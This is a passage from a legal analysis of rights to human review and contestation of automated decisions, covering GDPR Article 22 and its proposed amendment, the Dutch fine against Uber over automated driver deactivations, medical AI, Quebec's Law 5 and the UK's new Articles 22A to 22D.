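The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. Article 22(3) does not specify who must carry out the human intervention, what grounds the person can rely on, or what happens if she is right. Kaminski and Urban describe it as a broad standard, which leaves companies and national governments to work out the procedure. Other parts of the GDPR fill some of the gaps. The controller must tell her within a month, or three in complicated cases, what it has done about her request or why it has done nothing. It must also correct inaccurate data, and she can complain to the data protection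 authority and go to court.

But suppose that all the data about a borrower are accurate and the model has misjudged her. A bank employee looks at her payslips, listens to her and still refuses the loan. The GDPR doesn't specify what would make the refusal wrong, or expressly require the bank to lend to someone who would have repaid. A data protection authority could check whether the employee had the power to change the decision and whether the explanation was adequate, but its job isn't to judge whether she is a good credit risk. A Medicare reviewer, by contrast, applies coverage rules and can order the insurer to pay.

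Lenders are generally free to choose their customers, and a regulator that second-guessed every refusal would in effect be setting their credit policy. Requiring lenders to correct demonstrable mistakes and explain why they uphold a refusal would interfere much less.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a bill that would amend several of the EU's data laws. The bill has not become law. It is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is part of the same package.

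The Commission wanted to replace the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions with a statement of when controllers may make them. It would have kept the three exceptions but added to the first that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". According to the recital, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), the aim was greater legal certainty.

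The meaning of "necessary" in the contract exception was unclear. Given enough time, a human could make almost any lending decision, so the exception covers almost nothing if "necessary" means that no human could do the job. But it covers nearly every online lender if automation only has to be convenient.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, opposed both changes. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* argues that the new wording would turn a ban with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, and that automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services. The first point seems overstated, because a rule that controllers may automate decisions "only where" an exception applies still forbids automating them in other cases. The second is stronger, because under the Commission's text a lender with plenty of loan officers could have automated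 every refusal without showing why it needed to.

The Commission's proposal kept the right to contest. The rewrite would have permitted some automated decisions that the GDPR forbids, so more people might have had this right, but only because the ban would have protected fewer people. The drafting was also careless, because it moved the list of permitted decisions from paragraph 2 to paragraph 1 without updating Article 22(3), which attaches the right to decisions listed in "paragraph 2".

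EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) explains that the Council's compromise text of 20 February 2026 deleted both the proposed amendment to Article 22 and the recital, which would leave the article as it is. The United Kingdom, which has its own version of the GDPR, has relaxed its rules on automated decisions.

The February text did keep a change to the right of access, which CK used to seek her explanation. The Commission had proposed letting controllers refuse requests from people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A lender might have used this against an applicant who wanted evidence for a dispute about a loan. The Council's version requires the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention, for example that someone sent large numbers of near-identical requests solely to cause harm. EDRi wanted no change, but the Council's wording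 is much less of a threat to someone with a genuine grievance.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on the bill on 21 October 2026, and Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The two institutions will then negotiate a final text with the Commission. Members of Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the bill's provisions on the GDPR and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*. The Commission's version of Article 22 could return during the negotiations. Until a new law takes effect, the existing Article 22 applies, as the CJEU has interpreted it.

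## Uber's automated driver deactivations

The largest fine so far for breaching Article 22 concerns Uber drivers. Drivers need an active account in Uber's app to get trips, so they can't earn from the platform if Uber deactivates their account, temporarily or permanently. According to the Dutch data protection authority, Uber left some deactivation decisions entirely to software between 2018 and 2022.

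### The French complaint and the Dutch fine

Uber's systems flagged some drivers for low customer ratings and others for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a summary by the French data protection authority (CNIL), suspected fraud led to temporary deactivation, and low ratings to temporary or permanent deactivation.

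A group of 171 French drivers went to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained to the CNIL on their behalf in 2020 and added to the complaint in 2021. The complaint also covered poor information and transfers of data outside the EU, so some of the 171 may not have lost access to their accounts.

Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads on cross-border cases. Uber's is in Amsterdam, so the CNIL passed the case to the Dutch authority, which dealt with the complaint in stages. It fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU. In August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000 for the deactivations. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR.

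The European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, reports that Uber violated Article 22, which bans solely automated decisions, and Article 13, by not telling drivers enough about those decisions. The Dutch authority treated even a temporary deactivation as a significant effect, because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn. It also found that Uber has since stopped both violations.

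Neither Uber nor the authority had published the full decision when The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* appeared in August. The finding implies that none of the exceptions in Article 22 covered the deactivations, but the authority's reasons would matter to other companies. For example, a platform that detects fraud in progress would want to block the account within minutes, and might argue that its contract with the driver makes this necessary.

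### Uber's defence

Uber disputes some of the facts. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent deactivation. The Dutch regulator says that software permanently removed some drivers with low ratings. In *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, Gore-Langton (2026) reports Uber saying that it "no longer" removes drivers permanently by software alone, which suggests that it once did. But this wording is a journalist's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence against Uber's denial.

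Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud, and the authority has not published a total. The figure also weakens any argument that human review would have been impractical, since 126 a year is about one every three days.

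The number of people affected is a legitimate factor in setting a fine, but the GDPR's upper limit depends on turnover, and for Uber it is 4%. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of roughly €44.5 billion.

Uber says that the authority examined policies it discontinued years ago, and that it now offers human reviews and a chance to appeal (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). These are improvements, but an appeal comes after the driver has lost some income. An appeal also doesn't change that software alone made the original decision, so it can't by itself take a deactivation outside Article 22.

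Uber has appealed against the fine, and no court had given a final ruling by 8 October 2026, when the European Data Protection Board published its summary.

### What counts as meaningful human involvement

Article 22 still applies if an employee simply approves whatever the software suggests. According to the guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities, as summarised in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), human involvement must be more than symbolic, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

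The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test to Uber in April 2023, in a case separate from the French complaint. Uber had permanently deactivated four drivers for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes the process Uber said it followed. Software checked for fraud using dozens of rules, and then two members of a risk team made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's findings.

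The lower court had accepted that people were involved, but the Court of Appeal rejected Uber's account for three of the four drivers. It found that Uber had not shown that the checks were "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Turner, 2023). There was no sign that anyone on the risk team in Kraków had contacted these three drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a suspended driver before deciding whether to make the deactivation permanent.

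The fourth driver had a personal interview before Uber deactivated the account. The court considered this enough to make real human involvement plausible, so it did not find a breach of Article 22 in that driver's case.

Taken together, the guidelines and the judgment suggest what a company should be able to show:

- **Contact with the driver.** Someone heard the driver's side before deciding. This is what distinguished the fourth driver's case.
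- **Power and competence to disagree.** The reviewer could overrule the software and knew enough to do so.
- **Other evidence.** The reviewer looked beyond the software's flag, for instance at whether a closed road explained a detour. A protocol that requires this is not enough if there is no sign that anyone followed it.
- **Records of actual cases.** These should show what the reviewer considered and how it affected the outcome.
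- **Specific reasons.** The fourth driver's deactivation message described the behaviour that led to it, whereas the other three messages gave no details. The court did not make this a separate test, but someone who has investigated a case should be able to explain it.

Statistics could also help show whether reviewers weigh the evidence. If they spend a few seconds on each case, as patients allege Cigna's doctors did, they can hardly be doing so. A low rate of disagreement with the software is harder to interpret, because even a careful reviewer will rarely disagree with software that is nearly always right.

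The court's approach also helps people who cannot prove how a decision about them was made. A driver cannot see what happens in an office in Kraków, and a borrower cannot see how often a bank departs from a credit score. The court expected Uber to explain what its staff had contributed, and ruled against the company when it did not.

But human involvement can also leave a driver with fewer rights. The court held that the GDPR's right to an explanation of the logic applies only to solely automated decisions, so it rejected the fourth driver's request. A company that holds one genuine interview may therefore not have to explain the software to the driver, even if the software's flag persuaded the interviewer. Metikoš criticises this reading and prefers that of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted such a request although the decision was not solely automated.

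### The drivers' accounts and lost income

The fine goes to the Dutch state, and the official summary mentions no order to reopen accounts or repay lost income. A driver whom Uber suspended in 2018 had to wait eight years even for the finding, and the complaint itself took about six of those years. The Dutch authority began investigating the related data transfers in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*, so most of the delay came after the case reached the Netherlands.

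The fine still helps drivers because it gives Uber and other platforms a strong reason to involve people in future decisions, which protects even drivers who would never complain. But a driver who wants compensation for past losses generally has to go to court.

The GDPR entitles people to compensation for damage caused by a breach, but causation could be difficult to prove. Uber might argue that a human would have looked at the same trips and made the same decision. If that is true, the automation may not have caused the driver any loss, even though it was unlawful. She would have a much stronger claim if she could show that the suspicion was mistaken, for example because the supposed detour avoided a closed road.

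Many individual claims would also be small. A driver who normally takes home €100 a day and was suspended for three days lost about €300, which is hardly worth a lawsuit. A collective claim makes more sense, and PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers seek their data, told Sterling that it was preparing one. *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* (Booth, 2026) describes a separate class action over how Uber sets drivers' pay.

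Some drivers have obtained more by suing individually. In 2021 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers it had dismissed, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Reinstatement is probably the remedy a deactivated driver wants most. However, Uber took no part in the case, so the court gave a default judgment and did not test the company's account of its human checks.

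The 2023 appeal was about information, not reinstatement. The court required Uber to disclose the main factors in its automated decisions and their relative weight, in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons. Trade secrecy did not justify withholding everything. Uber failed to comply. *Uber fined after 'robo-firing' drivers* (Faragher, 2023) reports that in October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ordered the company to pay two drivers €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. The payment was a penalty for ignoring a court order and was not based on the drivers' lost income.

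### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives people who work through apps such as Uber's the right to an explanation and a review of decisions that software made or supported. This removes much of the incentive to argue about whether a decision was solely automated.

| When a platform deactivates a driver | GDPR, software decided alone | GDPR, a person was meaningfully involved | Platform Work Directive |
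|---|---|---|---|
| Must the platform tell her about the software? | Yes | No specific duty | Yes, including software that only supports decisions |
| Can she get reasons? | Yes, on request | Not about the software's logic, on the Amsterdam court's reading | Yes, in writing, by the day the decision takes effect |
| Can she get a human review? | Yes, if an exception made the decision lawful | No | Yes, with a written reply within two weeks |
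| Must the platform change a wrong outcome? | No express duty | No express duty | Yes, if the decision infringed her rights; if it cannot, it must compensate her |
| Can she go to an outside body? | Data protection authority or court | The same, if she alleges another breach | Data protection authority or court |

The directive also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. It has no exception for contracts or consent, so a platform could not justify an automatic suspension on those grounds. A platform could still have an employee click "approve" on every suspension, but it would gain less by doing so because the driver would still be entitled to written reasons and a review. She could also discuss the decision with a contact person who has the training and authority to deal with it.

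The directive's duty to correct decisions applies only when a decision infringes the driver's rights. Suppose Uber suspends a driver for a detour she took to avoid a closed road. Whether Uber's factual mistake infringes her rights may depend on her contract and on national law. A reviewer who accepts that the road was closed would presumably restore her account anyway, but the directive does not expressly require every factual error to be corrected.

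Most of these protections do not require a worker to be an employee. This matters because the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in January 2026 that Uber drivers were independent contractors (Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri, 2026, *The EU Platform Work Directive*). But the directive's article on explanations and reviews excludes "business users", a category from a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms that can include self-employed people. Uber drivers may fall outside that category, since the CJEU ruled in 2017 that Uber's service was essentially transport and not just online intermediation. Even if the exclusion applied, a human would still have to make any decision to suspend them.

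Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a state is late, a driver there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company such as Uber, because a directive binds only governments until national law puts it into effect. She still has her rights under the GDPR.

The directive does not help people who apply for ordinary jobs. If software rejects their applications, they must rely mainly on the GDPR. Europe's data protection authorities plan a coordinated enforcement action on automated recruitment in 2027. In such actions, national authorities examine the same subject in parallel and can follow up with formal investigations.

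Human involvement is harder to judge in recruitment. If software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the top 20 applications, a person has been meaningfully involved in choosing whom to hire. But nobody has considered the other 480 applicants, and each could reasonably argue that the software alone rejected them.

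## Applying the GDPR's right to patients

Hospitals and doctors are controllers under the GDPR, just as banks and Uber are, so patients might be able to use Article 22 to contest a diagnosis even though device law gives them no such right. Van Kolfschooten (2024) examines this idea in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right not to be subject* and finds no specific right in EU or national law to refuse an automated medical decision. Patients can refuse an operation by a robot because surgery requires their consent, but this doesn't entitle them to a human surgeon.

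### Three levels of automation

Van Kolfschooten examines whether medical AI meets Article 22's three conditions: there must be a decision, software alone must make it, and it must have a significant effect. She groups medical AI systems by how much they leave to the doctor.

At the lowest level, a tool classifies a photograph, and a dermatologist makes the diagnosis after seeing both the photograph and the classification. The diagnosis clearly has a significant effect, because the patient's treatment depends on it, but it is much less clear that software alone made the decision. Article 22 doesn't apply if the dermatologist considers the case properly, but it may well apply if she merely copies the tool's answer. Her signature doesn't show which she did. Van Kolfschooten cites evidence that clinicians tend to follow software, and thinks the question probably has to be settled case by case.

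The man with the mole would have to argue that his family doctor was not meaningfully involved in the decision. She saw the mole, and if she also felt it and asked whether it had changed, she used information the software lacked. Giorgetti, Contissa and Basile (2025), in *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship*, mention skin texture as something a machine may miss. But they also warn that a doctor who can't follow the software's reasoning may have to accept its answer completely or ignore it. If her notes contain only the tool's result, the man has a reasonable argument. A court that followed the Amsterdam judges in the Uber case would expect her practice to show what she had contributed.

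At the middle level, the software sorts images into positive and negative and shows the doctor only the borderline ones. Van Kolfschooten doubts that such a system decides alone, but the answer seems to differ from patient to patient. If the software classifies an image as clearly negative, no doctor looks at it, and the decision seems to be solely automated. Article 22 would then protect a patient whose melanoma the software classifies as clearly benign, who needs that protection more than a patient whose image a doctor reads. The hospital might reply that a family doctor passes on the result, but a doctor who has only the result can't do much to change it.

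At the highest level, the system acts by itself. Van Kolfschooten gives the example of a possible future AI insulin pump. It would combine sensor readings with data from a fitness tracker, the phone's location and hand movements to learn the patient's habits and deliver insulin accordingly. Each dose is arguably a decision, no human takes part, and it affects the body directly, although a tiny adjustment might not be significant in itself.

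The right to contest is of little use for a single dose of insulin, because the pump delivers it before the patient can object. She would do better to contest what the system has learned, for instance if it keeps mistaking another gesture for eating. Van Kolfschooten suggests that the pump could record the reasons for each dose, such as food or exercise, and let the patient ask for more information.

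### How far the SCHUFA ruling carries over

In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU treated a credit score as a decision because lenders drew strongly on it. Van Kolfschooten thinks this makes a broad reading of Article 22 possible in medicine. A tool that gives a mole an 80% probability of being benign also produces a score about a person. The court's concern about explanations also applies, because a doctor may be no better able to explain how the tool produced its score than a bank is to explain how SCHUFA produced its own.

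Other parts of the ruling are harder to apply to patients. The CJEU's test concerned a company that uses a score to decide about a contract, and a diagnosis is not that kind of decision. The ruling also dealt with a score that one company sold to another. A hospital that runs the software itself is responsible for both the score and the diagnosis, and can argue that the score was only a step in its doctor's reasoning.

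The largest difference is in the evidence. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. There is no such general finding about doctors, and van Kolfschooten accepts that they don't always follow the software's advice. Statistics on how often doctors agree with the software wouldn't show how much they rely on it. If a dermatologist and a tool each classify 95% of moles correctly, they will agree on at least 90% of them even if neither influences the other. Better evidence would be how often the dermatologist overrules the tool when it is wrong, or how often she changes her first opinion after seeing its answer.

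A doctor could prove her independence by deciding before she looks at the tool's answer. *The Right to Explanation in AI* (Noë, Bouhouita-Guermech and Zawati, 2025) points out that this might remove the time savings that make the tool attractive.

Specialists are also unsure what counts as a decision. For *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (2023), Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues held workshops in the United Kingdom with 31 people, including developers, pathologists and patient representatives. UK data protection law then had its own Article 22. The participants discussed software that helps analyse cells from the gullet for early signs of cancer. They could not say whether the software's report would count as a decision or was just another test result for a doctor to consider.

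### Consent and the limits on health data

If Article 22 does apply, the hospital must first show that it may automate the decision. This is harder with health data. Under Article 22(4) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the hospital may base a solely automated decision on health data only if the patient has explicitly consented or the processing is necessary for a substantial public interest laid down in law. It must also have suitable safeguards. Van Kolfschooten at one point lists contractual necessity as another route, but a contract isn't enough by itself under Article 22(4).

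For ordinary care, a hospital can process health data under Article 9(2)(h) of the GDPR, which covers diagnosis and treatment and doesn't require the patient's consent to the processing. But Article 22(4), which restricts fully automated decisions based on health data, does not include that ground. A hospital that wants software to clear patients' skin photographs without human review will therefore probably have to ask each patient for consent, unless a law authorises the practice.

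Consent under the GDPR is different from consent to treatment. Before a patient agrees to an operation, the doctor has to discuss its benefits, risks and alternatives with her, in a way that suits her. Under data protection law, consent is one of several grounds for using someone's data. It has to be informed and freely given, but van Kolfschooten notes that the GDPR doesn't require the hospital to offer an alternative treatment. She doubts that patients are free to refuse when they need care, or that they can understand a complex tool well enough to give informed consent.

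Some of the British participants thought that offering a choice was a mistake. "The NHS is not designed for choice," one said, and others agreed that it could be unethical to spend scarce resources on letting patients choose how a laboratory reads their samples. But another concern in the workshops was that it may be unethical to leave patients who distrust AI with no other option.

A patient who consents keeps her right to contest. She can also withdraw her consent, but only for the future, so the hospital doesn't have to undo a result it has already given her.

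### Asking a hospital to reconsider

Suppose a skin clinic has obtained consent and lets software clear the photographs it classifies as low-risk. A woman gets a letter saying her mole is benign, and no doctor has looked at the picture.

The clinic was required to tell her that it automates such decisions, and she can ask why the software cleared her. Van Kolfschooten worried in 2024 that courts had not established what the GDPR's right to an explanation required, and considered informed consent a much stronger right. The CJEU has since partly settled this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, so the clinic would have to give her the same kind of explanation that a credit agency must give.

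She can then ask for human intervention. Van Kolfschooten observes that the intervention has to come after the automated decision, because Article 22 wouldn't apply if a doctor had been meaningfully involved earlier. A review after the letter may still be in time for a patient with a mole, provided the clinic doesn't take the full three months that the GDPR can allow for a reply. When the decision is made by a surgical robot, the harm may already have happened by the time anyone reviews it.

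Van Kolfschooten also doubts that the reviewing doctor can do much. The doctor may be unable to see where the software went wrong, may have lost skill by relying on it, and may fear liability for overruling it. These problems are serious when the software combines thousands of variables to choose a cancer drug. They matter less when it assesses a mole, because a dermatologist can examine the mole without knowing how the software works.

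The woman also has the right to express her point of view. She might say that the mole itches and has bled, which the photograph doesn't show. Article 22(3) doesn't oblige the clinic to act on this. Van Kolfschooten suggests that having to provide a channel for patients' views may lead clinics to consider them voluntarily. Medical law probably helps her more, because a dermatologist who ignores a report of bleeding risks a negligence claim.

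Finally, she can contest the result. Van Kolfschooten treats this as separate from human intervention and thinks a clinic might be allowed to settle the dispute automatically. That would be almost pointless if the same software analysed the same photograph again, so she should also ask for human intervention. If the dermatologist agrees that the mole looks suspicious, a doctor's ordinary duty of care, rather than the GDPR, determines what the clinic has to do next.

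### Correcting a medical opinion

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed. It applies whether or not a doctor was involved, so the man with the mole can use it, but it is of limited use against a diagnosis.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Can I Use the GDPR to have my medical records amended or erased?* distinguishes factual errors from professional opinions. A wrong date of birth is inaccurate, but a diagnosis is a "snapshot in time" of a professional's opinion, so the record stays accurate even if the opinion turns out to be mistaken, as long as the doctor really held it. Later doctors may also need the old diagnosis to understand why the patient received a certain drug. PANELFIT's *Right to Rectification* likewise limits the right to objective and factual data. According to CMS's *Belgian DPA clarifies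 the interaction between Belgian Patient's Rights Law and GDPR*, the Belgian regulator sees a medical record primarily as the physician's work tool.

The Data Protection Commission's *Case Studies Erasure* describes a patient who wanted a health care provider to erase records of an alleged misdiagnosis and produced a contradictory diagnosis from another provider. The first provider replied that an opinion from a different time can't be evidence that an earlier one was incorrect. This is too strong as a medical claim, since a melanoma found in the same spot a week later would be very good evidence of an earlier misdiagnosis. But the Commission only had to decide whether the file correctly recorded the original diagnosis, and found that it did. After the Commission became involved, the provider added a supplementary statement with the patient's view and the second diagnosis.

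The man could get a similar statement added to his file to warn later doctors not to rely on the first result. As with a HIPAA request, the record would still correctly report the tool's output, so it probably wouldn't help him to object that the snapshot argument is about professional opinions and that a software output isn't one.

He would have a much better case if the tool's input contained a mistake. If the practice had uploaded another patient's photograph or entered the wrong age, it would have to correct the error. Under Article 18 he could also ask the practice to stop using the disputed data, with some exceptions, while it checked them. The GDPR doesn't expressly require the practice to run the tool again after correcting the data, though a sensible doctor would.

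### The case for a health-conformant reading

Van Kolfschooten concludes that Article 22 could protect patients if courts and regulators gave it a "health-conformant" reading, interpreting it in light of the values behind patients' rights, such as autonomy and physical integrity. She doesn't want a general ban on automated medical decisions, and hopes that the approach will eventually lead to a special EU-wide right for patients. She leaves most of the details open, but a court that took her approach might hold that a doctor who habitually follows the software isn't meaningfully involved, and might expect a hospital to discuss alternatives before it asks for consent.

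She acknowledges that patients often can't find out whether a decision was automated, and that objecting to automation doesn't guarantee a different result.

Another problem is that a broad reading of Article 22 extends its ban as well as the right to contest. If the lesion tool's answer counts as a solely automated decision, the family doctor can't use it without explicit consent or a special law, however accurate it is. Some practices might give up a tool that finds melanomas their doctors would miss. Participants in Redrup Hill and colleagues' workshops warned that not using AI can also harm patients when a health service is overstretched. Lawmakers could avoid this by giving patients a right to a review without a ban, but a court interpreting Article 22 can't easily separate the right from the ban.

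Workshop participants raised another objection, which they called AI exceptionalism. Patients have never had a say in how laboratories process their samples, and some pathologists and developers saw no reason to treat software differently. This is a good argument against a special right to refuse AI, but a weaker one against letting patients have a result re-examined, since re-examination would also help a patient whose slide a tired pathologist misread. One participant said that transparency matters most when errors occur, because patients then need to be able to seek redress and second opinions.

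Enforcement is also less promising than van Kolfschooten suggests. She considers the GDPR easier to invoke than some patients' rights, because there are independent data protection authorities and hospitals have data protection officers. The Irish authority could order a clinic to provide a human review that the clinic had refused, but it says it will never decide whether a diagnosis was correct, because it has neither the power nor the expertise.

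### Quebec's Law 5

In the Canadian province of Quebec, a health information act known as Law 5, in force since July 2024, gives patients rights over automated decisions. Under section 65 (Québec Official Publisher, 2023), a health body that makes a decision "based exclusively on automated processing" must tell the patient so no later than when it informs her of the decision. If she asks, it must tell her what information it used, that she can have that information corrected, and the reasons and main factors behind the decision. It must also give her the opportunity to present her observations to a staff member or professional who is in a position to review the decision.

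| When software alone decides about a patient | GDPR | Quebec's Law 5 |
|---|---|---|
| May the hospital do this? | Only with explicit consent or under a public-interest law | Section 65 does not forbid it |
| Must it tell her? | Yes | Yes |
| Can she get reasons? | Yes, on request | Yes, on request |
| Can she get a human review? | Yes | She can put her case to someone able to review the decision |
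| Must it change a wrong outcome? | No express duty | No express duty |
| Can she go to an outside body? | Data protection authority or court | Commission d'accès à l'information, Quebec's information regulator |

Law 5 is stronger on correcting records. A patient can ask for a correction if information is "inaccurate, incomplete or equivocal", and "equivocal" might cover an ambiguous note that the GDPR's wording does not. If the hospital refuses, she can have her request attached to the record and ask the Commission to review the refusal. The hospital then generally has to prove that the information doesn't need correcting, unless it got the information from her or with her consent. The Commission can order a correction. But this procedure is about information in the file, so the Commission probably wouldn't rule on a diagnosis any more readily than the Irish regulator.

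The word "exclusively" causes the same difficulty as "solely" in the GDPR. Noë and colleagues say that a literal reading excludes most everyday medical AI, including triage tools and diagnostic aids, because a human reviews the output. The law doesn't define the term, so hospitals have to interpret it for now. Noë and colleagues expect cautious hospitals to use less AI than those that read the law narrowly, which would make patients' access to it uneven.

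Noë and colleagues mainly object that the right to an explanation adds little to what doctors already owe their patients. Quebec doctors must explain a diagnosis, the proposed treatment and its risks, and probably have to disclose that they used AI. Noë and colleagues compare this to telling a patient about a blood test without describing how the laboratory works. They consider Law 5 largely a performance to calm public fears if it covers only decisions that software makes alone. If it covers every decision that software assists, they think it would burden doctors with explaining systems that may be impossible to explain.

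The comparison with a blood test is only partly convincing. Giorgetti and colleagues point out that traditional tests give the doctor information to interpret, whereas diagnostic AI often suggests a diagnosis. A doctor's duty to inform also mainly helps patients who are deciding about a treatment, and the man with the mole had none to decide about. Section 65 requires the "principal factors and parameters" behind a decision, which is far less than a full account of a neural network.

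The criticism also leaves out the other half of section 65. A doctor who has explained a diagnosis has met her duty to inform, but that duty doesn't require her to arrange for someone to hear the patient's objections. Mike (2026) similarly argues that contesting a decision under Article 22 requires genuine human oversight and rights to challenge, as well as an explanation.

Noë and colleagues nevertheless say that Law 5 would have to cover all AI-assisted decisions to protect patients meaningfully, although they think this would be onerous for doctors. They point to France, where the right to an explanation covers any administrative decision that a public body bases on an algorithm. They want developers to share the burden, for example by building tools that give a rationale along with the diagnosis. Such a rationale could help the man with the mole if it showed that the tool had relied on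 a shadow in the photograph, but he would still need a doctor willing to look again.

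## Newer rights to human review in the United Kingdom, Colorado and California

The automated-decision rights in Quebec's health information act and the EU's Article 22 apply only when software makes a decision alone. The United Kingdom, Colorado and California have recently written or rewritten similar rights. The UK and California's privacy agency kept that limit, but Colorado lets people ask for a review even if an employee took part in the decision.

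Suppose a woman applies to rent a flat. The letting company's software scores her 41 out of 100 and recommends refusing anyone below 60. Her score is low mainly because she has no rental history for the past three years, when she was living with her sick mother. An employee opens the day's list of recommended refusals, spends a few seconds on each, and confirms them all. The company's data about her are accurate, but she would have paid the rent.

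### The United Kingdom's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, with an Article 22 much like the EU's. On 5 February 2026, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which do not apply to earlier decisions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

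Under the old rule, the letting company would have needed one of the same three exceptions as in the EU, such as the woman's explicit consent. Now it needs none of them. It still needs a lawful basis for using her data, as it would for any other purpose, and Article 22C requires it to provide safeguards. These must let her:

- get information about the decision;
- make representations about it;
- obtain human intervention from the company;
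- contest the decision.

More people now have these rights, because more automated decisions are lawful. But the company no longer has to justify leaving the decision to software. If it offers the safeguards, objecting is largely up to each tenant.

Article 22C leaves the procedure about as undefined as the EU's version does. Neither specifies what the company must do if the woman turns out to be right.

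She has these rights only if the decision was solely automated, which Article 22A defines as having no meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. A tenancy score is profiling and the employee looked at nothing else, so she has a good argument that approving a list in bulk was not meaningful involvement. If the employee had read her application and phoned a previous landlord before refusing her, she would have no rights under Article 22C.

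In practice, she doesn't know what the employee did. A company that believes its employee's click was meaningful will also believe that it doesn't have to tell her anything. In a *Briefing* for the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, delli Santi (2025) recommended extending the rights to partly automated decisions, which would have avoided this problem, but Parliament did not do so.

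Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful human involvement. The minister could decide that bulk approval isn't enough, which would help the woman, or that it is, which would leave her without any of the safeguards. Ministers also have a separate power over the safeguards themselves, which is safer for her because they can use it to add requirements but not to amend Article 22C.

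### Health data, the police and the regulator

Patients keep more of the old protection than tenants do, because Article 22B still restricts significant decisions that software makes based wholly or partly on special categories of data, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion. The organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. If it relies on public interest, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law. A British skin clinic that wanted software to clear photographs without a doctor would probably still have to ask each patient for consent.

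The rules for the police and the intelligence services are weaker. The police can withhold all four safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, as long as a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The suspect is not told about this review and cannot contribute to it. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The letting company's refusal would not meet that test, because the employee could have rejected the recommendation.

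The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), opened a consultation on updated guidance on 31 March 2026. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the public sector, advises public bodies to ensure that reviewers are competent, act promptly and really consider each case. The letting company's employee did not really consider any case. How strictly the ICO and the courts apply the statutory test will matter more than advice like this.

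If the company refuses to review her case, the woman can complain to it under a statutory procedure that began on 19 June 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. She can also complain to the ICO, or sue for compliance or compensation.

### Judicial review of decisions that an official approves

If the woman had instead applied to a council for social housing, and a housing officer had briefly read her file before approving the software's refusal, the officer's involvement might have been just enough to take the decision outside Article 22C. Samiul Huq argues that decisions a human formally takes are still open to judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. The argument relies on the Tameside duty to inquire.

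The duty takes its name from a 1976 case in which the House of Lords ruled against an education secretary who had ordered Tameside council to go ahead with abolishing its grammar schools. Lord Diplock framed the issue as whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The same test applies to a housing officer, and one who relied on a score without finding out that it penalised people for living with relatives arguably didn't take reasonable steps.

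This approach avoids the argument about whether software decided alone, because it concerns the human's failure to inquire. If a council insists that its officer made the decision, it becomes more natural to ask what the officer knew. Article 22C becomes relevant again if the council instead says that the software decided.

However, the duty is not very demanding. Courts largely let the public body decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought it had enough information. The woman would have to bring her claim promptly, and normally within three months. If she won, the court would usually send the decision back to the council, which could refuse her again after a proper inquiry. She could not use judicial review against a private letting company. A patient could in principle use it against a public hospital's policy on AI, but a dispute about a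 wrong diagnosis would normally be a negligence claim.

### Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI Act

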